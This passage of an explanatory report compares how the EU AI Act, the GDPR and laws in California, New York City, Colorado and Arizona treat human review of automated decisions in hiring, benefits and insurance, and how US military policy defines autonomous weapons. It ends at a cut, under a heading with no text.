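Openly automating a decision costs far less than having a person properly review it, so an employer under pressure now has an honest alternative to pretending that someone did. Token review still costs the least, and whether employers avoid it depends on how likely a regulator or court is to ask for evidence of real review. The Amsterdam ruling and the ICO's advice to record how a person was involved both make that evidence harder to fake.

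On these figures, a person in the UK reviews only 21 of the 700 rejections, because only those candidates were confident enough to ask. Under the EU's rule, all 700 should get a real review unless an exception applies. That protects candidates better if authorities enforce it, but worse if companies respond with token reviewers, because candidates then get neither a real review nor the safeguards for automated decisions.

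Both laws also leave open whether a reviewer improves decisions. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city used real discretion and still did worse than the algorithm. A hiring manager could also meet all of the ICO's criteria and turn away more good candidates than the software would have. Having a person consider each application has some value in itself, but an employer that wants more accurate decisions would have to measure the manager's results separately.

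## Autonomy and human oversight in the EU AI Act

A bank's lending decisions can fall outside the GDPR's limits on automation if a loan officer genuinely assesses each application. That review does not change how the EU's AI Act classifies the bank's scoring software, which is high-risk because of its purpose. What the Act requires depends on three separate questions: whether software is an AI system, whether it is high-risk, and what the people overseeing it must be able to do. A system's autonomy helps determine whether the Act covers it and how closely people must oversee it, but has almost no bearing on whether it is high-risk.

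### How little autonomy an AI system needs

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates "with varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition covers systems whether or not they keep learning after their release.

The Act's definition of an AI system requires very little autonomy. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret this as excluding only software that people operate entirely by hand. A system has enough autonomy even if a person supplies every input, as long as it works out the output by itself. One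 of the Commission's examples is an expert system (a program built from specialists' knowledge) that produces a recommendation from facts a person has given it.

Human review of a recommendation also does not affect whether the software counts as an AI system under the Act. The Commission describes a recruitment system's suggested hire as a potential decision for people to evaluate, which becomes a decision if the employer applies it automatically. The software is an AI system in both cases. The Act uses "autonomy" more broadly than everyday speech does, because a system only has to produce its own output, even if a person must approve it before it is used.

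Most software would pass that test, so the definition distinguishes AI systems from other software mainly by requiring that they infer. Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Commission's examples of excluded software include a database filter that finds last month's customers, a chess program that searches through moves with a preset scoring formula, and a forecast that repeats last week's average temperature.

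It is often unclear whether software that applies experts' rules counts as AI under the Act. In its guidelines, the Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI because they draw conclusions from encoded knowledge, but elsewhere it mentions certain medical expert systems that are not AI. A bail tool that adds up points for a defendant's record is also hard to classify. If officials chose the points themselves, the tool is probably outside the definition. If analysts derived them from data, the answer may depend on whether a court considers the method a "basic statistical learning rule", which the Commission also excludes. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle such cases.

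### Machine learning inside a simulation

The Commission also excludes some machine learning, such as a learned component that approximates the physics of clouds or turbulence in a weather model to speed up the forecast. It accepts that such software can infer, but excludes it because the component improves the computing performance of an established model without changing how the system makes decisions. It adds that years of established use may indicate that a system does only basic data processing.

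A physics-based model used to forecast hurricanes, such as the GFS, would remain outside the Act's definition of an AI system even if it used a learned cloud component, because its equations would still produce the storm track. Google DeepMind's hurricane model has no such equations, so it is almost certainly an AI system. But both models give forecasters a predicted track that they have to check.

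A surrogate model, which replaces a whole simulation, is harder to classify. It speeds up physics-based work, which suggests that the Act's definition of an AI system excludes it. But in the Commission's example, the learned estimates feed into an established physics model, whereas a full surrogate runs without one. That difference seems important enough for a court to treat the surrogate as an AI system.

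The Commission's reasons for the exclusion are not very convincing. A technique that has long been used can still infer, and Article 3(1) contains no exception for improving computing performance. A learned cloud component can also fail in weather unlike its training data and pass the error on to the forecast. NASA makes no such exception for surrogates used in critical decisions.

The exclusion is easier to defend on practical grounds, because it keeps much ordinary scientific software out of a law about AI. It matters little for weather forecasting, which is not one of the Act's high-risk areas, but it could matter more for software that protects a water supply, because the high-risk list includes safety components of critical infrastructure.

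### Why a reviewer does not change the class

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess. Otherwise, its intended purpose must appear in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment, essential services, law enforcement and border control. The intended purpose is the use that the provider, usually the developer, describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

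The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose, so it does not affect whether Annex III covers the system. High-risk status brings a duty of human oversight, and a provider cannot avoid that status by adding an instruction that a person must approve every output. In the United States, by contrast, a clinician's ability to review the basis for advice can help exempt medical software from device regulation.

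One of the Commission's examples shows why it takes this position. A system flags possible fraud in applications for sickness benefit, and a case handler investigates each flagged claim. The handler decides whether there was fraud, but by then the flag has already exposed the applicant to extra scrutiny and perhaps a delayed or suspended payment. Clearing an honest applicant does not undo any delay.

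These guidelines are still a draft. The Commission published them on May 19, 2026, and its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* lists July 23 as the consultation's end date. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but it had not appeared by early December. The final version will not be binding either.

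### The four exemptions

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system on the Annex III list if the system does not materially influence the outcome of decisions, meaning it does not affect their substance. The system must also meet one of four conditions. The provider assesses this itself, and the European Commission interprets the conditions narrowly.

Software limited to narrow procedural tasks may convert documents into text, sort school applications by the grade applied for, detect duplicates, or flag incomplete forms so that staff can return them. It may not score or rank the material or label it "useful" or "less useful", because those labels affect what the official reads and how seriously they take it.

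**Improving completed human work.** A person must already have finished the task. The software may then make the text clearer or link each conclusion to its evidence, but it may not produce a materially different result or change anybody's rights or financial position. The Commission also allows software that flags errors or contradictions in finished work. That is harder to reconcile with the limit on changing the result, because an official who learns of a serious error ought to change it. The exemption presumably still applies if the software only points out the error and the official works out the correction.

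**Detecting patterns in past decisions.** Software may compare a teacher's grades, or an official's eligibility decisions, with earlier ones and report unusual differences. It may do so only after the person has completed the assessment, and it may not propose a new outcome. The provider must not intend it to replace or influence the assessment "without proper human review". The Commission interprets "proper" as meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer must consider the software's finding together with everything that went into the original assessment, and the software must give details of the discrepancy as well as flag it. A supervisor who changes a grade only because it was flagged as unusually high would not meet this standard.

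**Preparatory tasks.** Software may index, search or link material before the assessment begins. It may also give officials general information, such as the relevant legal provisions. A recommendation or evaluation specific to the case does not count as preparatory, because the Commission considers that it plays a "decisive role" in the decision.

Under the draft guidelines, a provider loses the preparatory exemption for any case-specific recommendation, even if no one has shown that officials follow it. The rule presumes that they do, which will sometimes be wrong. Staff in Allegheny County, for instance, regularly overrode the automatic flags, whereas a low SCHUFA score almost always led to a refusal. But the presumption lets regulators classify a product without first measuring how often each customer follows its recommendations.

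Human review does have some bearing on the exemptions, though. The Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits official, partly because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The exemption depends on this review because, if an official relies on the summary alone and it omits a diagnosis, the tool could easily cause a wrongful refusal. The official must therefore still do much of the reading that the tool is meant to save.

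### Profiling and combined systems

A system on the Annex III list is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, under which grouping people by age or height does not necessarily count. In one of the European Commission's examples, an employer uses software to look for inconsistencies in its recruiters' decisions, and the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The software cannot be exempt because it profiles the recruiters, even though they are not the ones applying for a job.

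The Commission treats several components as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person, so providers cannot avoid the rules by dividing a product into parts that look harmless separately. It applies the same approach to AI agents that carry out a series of linked actions. A component can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable and supplies nothing that shapes the decision.

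A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market. The Commission's draft also describes a duty to register the system in an EU database. Authorities can later reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemptions could be narrower than many providers expect.

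### What overseers must be able to do

Once a system is high-risk, the provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The people in charge of oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
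- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

The provider can build human oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to carry out. The measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a system that acts without approval may need stronger controls than one that only advises.

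With one exception, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output before anyone acts on it. Monitoring a system and being able to stop it may be enough. The Act also sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. Being aware of automation bias is a modest goal, given that the physicians in Pakistan still did much worse with flawed advice even though they had been trained in AI.

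Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them, according to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. An official who may reject a recommendation in theory but has two minutes per case arguably lacks that support. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

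Article 26(11), which the compliance company Blue Note Logic reproduces, may contain the most useful duty for people outside the organisation. A deployer of a system on the Annex III list must inform people if the system makes or helps make decisions about them. An applicant should therefore learn about the software even if an official made the decision, in which case the GDPR's special duties for automated decisions would not apply.

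*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the Commission's proposal for putting little emphasis on overseers' responsibilities. The final Act added more specific requirements, according to *EU AI Act human oversight*.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, for systems on the Annex III list and a year later for those covered by product safety laws. The July amendment moved these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendment, attributes implementation difficulties partly to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

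### Two people for a biometric match

The exception is remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not cover a passport gate that compares a traveller's face only with the photo in the passport, because the gate verifies a claimed identity. If the gate also searches a criminal database, that search counts as remote identification.

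These invented figures illustrate how a second reviewer can help. Suppose the software reports 100 matches, 80 correct and 20 wrong. Each reviewer confirms 95% of the correct matches and 25% of the wrong ones.

| | One reviewer | Two independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches confirmed | 76 | 72.2 |
| Wrong matches confirmed | 5 | 1.25 |

The second reviewer prevents about four wrong identifications and loses about four correct ones. That is a good trade-off if a wrong match leads to an innocent person's arrest, but a worse one if the search is for a missing child. The calculation assumes the reviewers make mistakes independently. If the wrong matches are lookalikes who would fool anyone, the second check may remove hardly any of them. The benefit will also shrink if the second reviewer sees the first one's answer, so "separately" should mean that each person judges the images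 alone.

The rule has a large gap because it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Two checks may be impractical when police are following a suspect through a station. But a wrong match in these areas can lead to detention or deportation, and lawmakers can remove the second check without having to replace it with another safeguard.

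### Four versions of a benefits tool

Suppose a welfare office buys software to help with applications for unemployment benefit. Its functions could range from removing duplicate documents to refusing claims, with these results under the Act and the draft guidelines:

| What the software does | Is it an AI system? | Is it high-risk? | Do Articles 14 and 26 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes duplicates | Only if it infers, for example by using a learned model | No, if this is all it does | No |
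| Cites relevant law | Yes, if it uses a language model | No, if the information is general | No |
| Recommends refusal to an official | Yes, if it infers the recommendation | Yes | Yes |
| Refuses automatically | Yes, if it infers the decision | Yes | Yes |

A program that deletes identical files by a fixed rule is probably not an AI system, while one trained to recognise different scans of the same payslip probably is. The trained program can still fall under the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, but it would lose that exemption if it started hiding documents it classified as unimportant.

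The legal search tool can be exempt as preparatory if it shows the official general rules, such as those on people who resign from a job. The European Commission would treat it as high-risk if the official asks whether a particular applicant had good cause to resign and the tool answers from the applicant's file. Because the same language model could do both, a provider that wants the exemption has to restrict what officials can ask, or at least what the tool will answer, and consistently describe the product as limited in this way.

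When the software recommends refusing an essential public benefit, it evaluates the applicant's eligibility, which is a high-risk use under Annex III. It cannot qualify for the exemption for preparatory tasks, and it will often also be profiling, because it evaluates the applicant's finances or behaviour. The system remains high-risk even though an official can reject the recommendation, and that power becomes part of the oversight the law requires. The official needs to understand the tool's limits, have enough information to interpret its recommendation, and have the authority and support to reject it. The office must also tell applicants that it uses the system.

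Software that refuses claims automatically is in the same class, but oversight has to work differently. Nobody sees a claim before the refusal goes out, so staff would need to watch for signs of error, such as refusals doubling after an update, and be able to stop the system and reverse its decisions. They would probably not notice that one applicant's employer had entered the wrong leaving date. Other laws may require a person to look at the claim, and the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions would also apply.

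If the office buys all four functions in one package, the provider may not be able to exempt the duplicate remover separately. When the remover's output feeds into the recommendation, the result could change if it wrongly deletes a payslip, so the whole package is one high-risk system.

Oddly, the table also shows that the Act covers a learned model that only advises an official but not a fixed rule that decides alone. Suppose the office refuses every claim from people with savings above a fixed limit, using a simple rule that officials wrote. The software probably falls outside the Act because it does not infer anything, even though no person reviews the refusals.

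### Whether purpose is the right test

Classifying by purpose lets providers know whether a product is high-risk before they sell it, which is when they have to design the means of oversight. Suppose two welfare offices buy the same recommendation tool, and officials follow 98% of its recommendations in one office and 60% in the other. If classification depended on the tool's actual influence, it might be high-risk only in the first office, and the provider would find out after installing it. Officials' habits could also change from year to year, and the classification would have to change with them.

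The purpose test also removes the incentive to add token reviewers, since a recruitment tool is no less high-risk when a manager merely clicks a button. Providers may instead be tempted to describe a recommendation as "preparatory information", which can save them a great deal. But authorities can compare that claim with the product itself, which is easier than finding out how carefully hundreds of managers read applications.

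The drawback is that the Act puts a tool whose advice officials often reject in the same class as one that refuses claims by itself, although Article 14 allows lighter oversight for a less autonomous system. An agency cannot change its tool's classification by paying for excellent review. If compliance is expensive, some agencies may give up useful tools. The Colorado child-protection trial suggests that this could do real harm, because workers there seem to have protected children better when they had a score to consider.

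EU lawmakers accepted a related complaint about product safety in July 2026, when they narrowed the definition of "safety component" because they feared that the old one made too many systems high-risk. The new definition depends on whether the provider intends the system to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, not on whether a person reviews its output.

A closed list of purposes also produces arbitrary boundaries. Software used to decide on unemployment benefit is high-risk, but the same entry does not cover software used to decide on tax relief, because the European Commission does not regard tax relief as a benefit. A family may need the money just as much in either case. The Commission can add uses to the list, but only after it notices a gap.

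General-purpose chatbots are a harder case because their providers do not build them for any one decision. The European Commission would not let a provider rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its marketing promotes those uses. An office that adapts an ordinary chatbot to assess claims can become subject to the provider's duties. But if one official pastes an applicant's file into a chatbot and asks what to do, that use may not appear in any contract, manual or sales brochure. A test based on the provider's documents is poorly suited to catching this use, even though the chatbot might influence the decision more than an approved tool would.

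Leaving software that follows fixed rules out of the AI Act is partly justified. The European Commission's *AI Act* explains that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a result, which makes unfair treatment in hiring or public benefits hard to detect. An applicant can read a savings limit and dispute it, so a special law is less necessary. This assumes that the office publishes the rule and the programmers implemented it correctly. If they entered a limit of €1,000 instead of €10,000, the software would wrongly refuse everyone with savings between those amounts, and the AI Act would not require human oversight.

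## US state laws that exempt, cover or require human review

If a recruiter reads an application before accepting software's advice to reject it, that review does not change how the EU AI Act classifies the software. In California, the same review can exempt the software from the state's rules on automated decisions. In Colorado, the software is presumed to have influenced the rejection unless the employer shows that it did not. California and some other states also require a licensed clinician to make the decision whenever a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary.

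### California's exemption

California's privacy regulations restrict technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A tool substantially replaces a person if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* sets three conditions for human involvement, and a business that fails to meet any one of them is using automated decision-making technology. The test is similar to the UK's definition of meaningful involvement.

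The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output. A recruiter who sees "62" beside a name has to know whether it is a percentile, a probability or a count of matching keywords. The condition does not mention error rates, although a score is hard to interpret without some idea of how often it is wrong.

The reviewer must also analyse the output together with any other information relevant to the decision. Businesses objected that nobody can read everything relevant, and the California Privacy Protection Agency replied in *FSOR Appendix B*, its response to public comments, that the reviewer does not have to analyse all of it. Other commenters asked the agency to require enough time and resources for the review. The agency refused, saying that analysing an output already includes devoting the necessary time to it. A regulator could cite that reply against an employer whose staff spend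 three seconds on each candidate, but a court might give it less weight than a requirement in the regulations themselves.

Finally, the reviewer must have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A junior recruiter who needs a manager's permission to keep a low-scoring candidate probably lacks that authority.

An employer that meets all three conditions avoids the duties that California attaches to automated decisions. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists these duties. The business must give notice before using the tool, explain on request how it processed the person's data, and offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Even an employer that doesn't meet the conditions need not offer the opt-out or the appeal if it uses a tool solely to assess whether candidates can do the job and the tool works without unlawful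 discrimination. The regulations apply only to larger businesses and those that handle or sell a lot of personal data.

### What earlier drafts covered

The California Privacy Protection Agency first proposed to cover tools that "substantially facilitate" human decisions. Littler's *Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity, and More* describes a draft that applied to software that was a key factor in hiring, pay or dismissal. Under that test, an employer would still have had duties if a recruiter read every application closely, as long as the software's score was a key factor in the decision. The agency's slides show that a draft also covered extensive profiling and the use of personal data to train such tools.

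In May 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency changed "facilitate" to "replace" in its draft regulations and dropped decisions about insurance, criminal justice and essential goods. It wanted to simplify compliance and focus on decisions made with no person involved, which it considered riskier. According to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, the regulations took effect on January 1, 2026. Businesses have until January 1, 2027, to comply with the part on automated decisions.

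Several commenters objected that a reviewer's presence does not make a tool low-risk, because people tend to over-rely on software. The experiments with radiologists and physicians support this objection. The agency answered that it had set a performance-based standard and that a business cannot "self-certify" that it is exempt. That is legally correct, but the business still makes the first decision about whether it is exempt. If it decides that it is, it sends no notice, so the applicant has little reason to complain.

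Littler, an employment law firm, notes in *California's Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* that a vendor's tool might avoid the regulations by enabling human review. But the regulations still apply unless someone carries out that review.

### What happened in New York City

One comment to the California agency claimed that businesses had already used minimal human involvement to avoid New York City's Local Law 144. That law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to hiring software that is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Employers who use such software must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates.

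The city's rules interpret the phrase narrowly. An employer is subject to the law only if it relies on the software's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. An employer can therefore stay outside the law by making the score one of five equal criteria, even if the score still decides who gets the job. Suppose the software and four managers each mark candidates out of 10. The software gives Ana 9 and Ben 3. The managers give Ana 7, 7, 7 and 7 and Ben 8, 8, 8 and 7. Ana wins by 37 to 34, although three managers preferred Ben and the fourth rated them equally. The software's marks had only a fifth of the weight, but they decided the result because they varied much more than the managers' marks.

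In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may not use such software, some may have concluded that their recruiters' discretion exempted them, and some may have ignored the law. Outsiders cannot tell these groups apart, because employers that consider themselves exempt do not have to publish their reasoning. The study is therefore consistent with the claim that employers escaped the law by pointing to human discretion, but it cannot show how many did.

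The city has not closed that gap through enforcement. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

### Colorado's test of influence

Colorado asks whether the software affected the result. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on May 14, covers technology that companies use to "materially influence" a consequential decision about work, housing, education, lending, insurance, health care or public benefits. The definition has two parts:

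- The output is more than a minimal factor in the decision (the bill's term is "non-de minimis").
- The output affects the outcome, including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending or classifying.

The law does not cover incidental, trivial or clerical uses. It also excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person, if they produce no score or recommendation that influences the outcome. It has no general exemption for outputs that a person has reviewed. If a ranking changes which candidates a recruiter rejects, the law covers the tool even though the recruiter made every rejection. The law has no minimum company size.

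The new law repealed Colorado's broader 2024 law before it took effect. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the old law treated a system as high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making it. A substantial factor had only to assist the decision and be *capable* of altering the outcome. Under the new law, the output must actually affect the outcome, which is harder to establish for any single applicant. The legislature also dropped most of the old duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that notices and individual rights replaced risk-management programmes and impact assessments.

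Human review enters the Colorado law mainly as a remedy. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, such as a rejection, the company must describe the decision and the software's role in it. The person can then ask to correct wrong facts, though not scores or predictions, and can request "meaningful human review". The reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
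- have training in how to conduct the review
- not default to the software's output
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limits, types of input and main factors

This is stricter than California's test, particularly because it rules out deferring to the output. But the company has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and only to people who ask. The review may also come after the employer has hired somebody else.

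Colorado's privacy act, an older statute, works more like California's exemption. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that a company may refuse a request to opt out of profiling if a person is sufficiently involved in the processing. The same review can therefore remove an applicant's right to opt out of profiling while leaving the applicant's other rights in place.

### Who has to prove influence

Nobody can observe whether a score changed a recruiter's mind, so much depends on what the law presumes. In August 2026 the state's Department of Law proposed two alternative standards. Both presumed in certain circumstances that a score had influenced the decision, and both let companies rebut that presumption. The law blog Byte Back (2026) thought the second would be easier for companies to meet. The department chose the second for its October draft. The attorney general adopted final rules on November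 19, after a public hearing at which the privacy group EPIC argued for stronger ones.

In *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, Staney (2026) writes that the rules presume material influence if the software produced a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviewed that output before or during the decision. To rebut this presumption, the employer needs evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time the recruiter had, and whether the recruiter could disagree.

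The October draft applied the presumption when the output was consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the software, so the rule penalises accuracy and discourages employers from paying for review.

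The objection has some force. Suppose software gives 100 applicants low scores, and a careful recruiter who sees the scores rejects 90 of them but would have rejected only 70 without the scores. The scores changed the outcome for 20 people, but the presumption covers all 90, so it is wrong for the other 70, as Crenshaw argues. But nobody can identify the 20, and if applicants had to prove influence individually, probably none of them could. The employer at least has the records. When influence is wrongly presumed, the employer has to send a letter and perhaps review the file again, but the rejection is not found to be unfair.

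Crenshaw is less persuasive on the later review. In its comments, the Chamber says the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override, omitting the provision on primary evidence and the ban on defaulting to the output.

### When Colorado's law will bite

The law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, but enforcement may start later. In April 2026 the AI company xAI challenged the 2024 law in federal court. The attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and the court ordered the pause to last until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The order extends to any law that replaced the 2024 one during the same legislative session. Read literally, it also protects companies from later action over anything they do during the pause. Enforcement was still suspended in early October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*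 (Mills, 2026).

After that, only the attorney general can enforce the law, since it gives individuals no new right to sue. Until 2030, companies will usually have 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A company that has never told its applicants about the software could therefore avoid a penalty by starting to tell them after a warning.

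### One rejected applicant in two states

Imagine an employer large enough for California's rules, with offices in Fresno and Denver. Its software reads applications for an accounting job, scores one applicant 41 out of 100 and recommends rejection, mainly because of a two-year gap in employment. The applicant was running a small business during those years, and the software failed to recognise it. What the two states require depends on what the recruiter does next:

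| The recruiter's part | Fresno | Denver |
|---|---|---|
| Studies the score and the application, then agrees | Exempt | Presumed covered, unless the employer can rebut it |
| Sees the score and clicks "reject" | Covered | Covered |
| Decides first and opens the score afterwards | Probably exempt | Probably not covered |
| None, because the software sends the rejection | Covered | Covered |

The states differ only in the first row, which describes the recruiter most employers would say they have. In Fresno, this recruiter can interpret the score, has read the file and is free to disagree, so the special rules do not apply and the applicant may never learn that software was involved. This holds even though the recruiter also overlooked the business, because California's conditions concern the review process, not whether the reviewer was right.

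In Denver, the employer must tell applicants about the software beforehand, perhaps through a link on its careers page. If the employer cannot rebut the presumption, it must also explain the software's role within 30 days. The applicant can then correct the employment history and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, although the employer might argue that reviewing every rejected accountant a second time is not commercially reasonable.

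A token reviewer matters in the second row. As written, neither state's law helps an employer whose recruiter merely clicks "reject". In practice, token review is much more tempting for the Fresno employer, because a convincing account of the review removes all of its duties. The Denver employer gains less from such an account because it must also explain why a score the recruiter looked at had no real effect.

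In the third row, the recruiter's judgement is independent because the score can't have affected it. An employer could adopt this order of work to stay outside both laws honestly, but it would lose most of the time the software was meant to save.

### Clinicians who must make the decision

Colorado's law will do little about health insurers that refuse claims. It covers insurance decisions, but treats insurers subject to the state's separate law on algorithms as already compliant. It also exempts devices that the FDA oversees and most organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, which include health plans.

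California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers to let an algorithm or other software tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that decision. Software may still approve requests without a clinician. This difference is sensible because a wrong refusal can leave a patient untreated, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

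Allegations against the insurer Cigna suggest that clinicians may sign off refusals with little review. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare diagnoses with the tests and procedures it considered acceptable for them. The system flagged mismatches, and company doctors signed off the refusals in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

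That comes to 100 hours in total, well under what one full-time doctor works in two months. At five minutes per claim, the same refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full-time for those two months. An insurer therefore has a strong financial reason to have doctors sign refusals without reading the claims.

Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, which checks the codes on common, low-cost procedures and speeds up payment to doctors. It also said that the check takes place after treatment, so it denies nobody care. If that is right, the danger to health is smaller than the headline figure suggests, and a doctor may not need long to confirm that a code is missing. But a patient can still have to pay the bill. A test may also have been necessary because of symptoms that the codes do not record, which a doctor cannot check in 1.2 seconds.

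Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. The judge ruled only on whether the allegations, if true, could support a legal claim.

California already allowed only clinicians to make these refusals when ProPublica published its report, so a rule about who decides was evidently not enough. A mandate also has to specify what the clinician does. Senate Bill 1120 now requires the clinician to consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. It covers any algorithm or software tool as well as AI, so an insurer can't avoid it by calling its system simple. Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, addresses refusals made in batches more directly. A medical director must review each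 refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

Neither law sets a minimum review time. A fixed minimum would be crude, since some refusals are obvious, and a doctor could satisfy it by leaving a file open on the screen. It would be more useful to make insurers log which documents the clinician opened and for how long, so that a regulator could find thousands of one-second refusals without waiting for a leak. Regulators could also have independent doctors reassess a random sample of refusals to test whether the decisions were right as well as whether somebody had read the file.

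Relying on patients to ask for review, as Colorado does for other decisions, would catch far fewer of these mistakes. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal, according to a company document cited by ProPublica. At that rate, about 15,000 of the 300,000 refusals would be reviewed. But federal law generally prevents states from applying insurance rules, including review mandates, to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and those employers' plans cover most Americans who get health insurance through a job.

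## Military target recommendations and the definition of an autonomous weapon

Under US military policy, software that proposes targets is usually not an autonomous weapon if a person chooses which of them to attack. The definition sets no standard for how carefully the person must choose. Officers who used an Israeli system in Gaza said they sometimes spent 20 seconds on a target. The law of armed conflict, however, requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target, and a quick approval may fall well short of that.

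### The definition in Directive 3000.09

The US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current definitions come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An autonomous weapon system, once switched on, "can select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator can watch it and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, but it may find, track and identify possible targets, decide when to fire, and steer itself to the target.

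An operator can select a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A model of tank is not a specific group, so a drone sent to destroy any tank of that model is choosing its own targets.

| System | Who selects the target | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks any tank of one model | The drone | Autonomous | Yes |
| Missile that homes in on a formation the operator chose | The operator | Semi-autonomous | No |
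| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while an operator supervises | The gun's software | Autonomous | No, because local defence is exempt |
| Software that lists suspected fighters for an officer to approve | The officer | Probably not a weapon system | No |

Three top officials must approve a weapon through the senior review before formal development and again before the armed forces field it, unless the deputy secretary waives the review for an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review but still need realistic testing, trained operators and a legal review.

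Designers of both kinds of weapon must ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, reports that the revision left the wording on human judgment unchanged and describes that wording as a centrepiece of the US position at the United Nations.

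The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive again and ordered yearly reviews after that. No new version seems to have become public by early December, though an unpublished one may exist. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo in January had apparently dropped the human-judgment requirement. But the president is unlikely to have ordered an update in June to a directive that was no longer in force.

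### How recommendation software falls outside the definition

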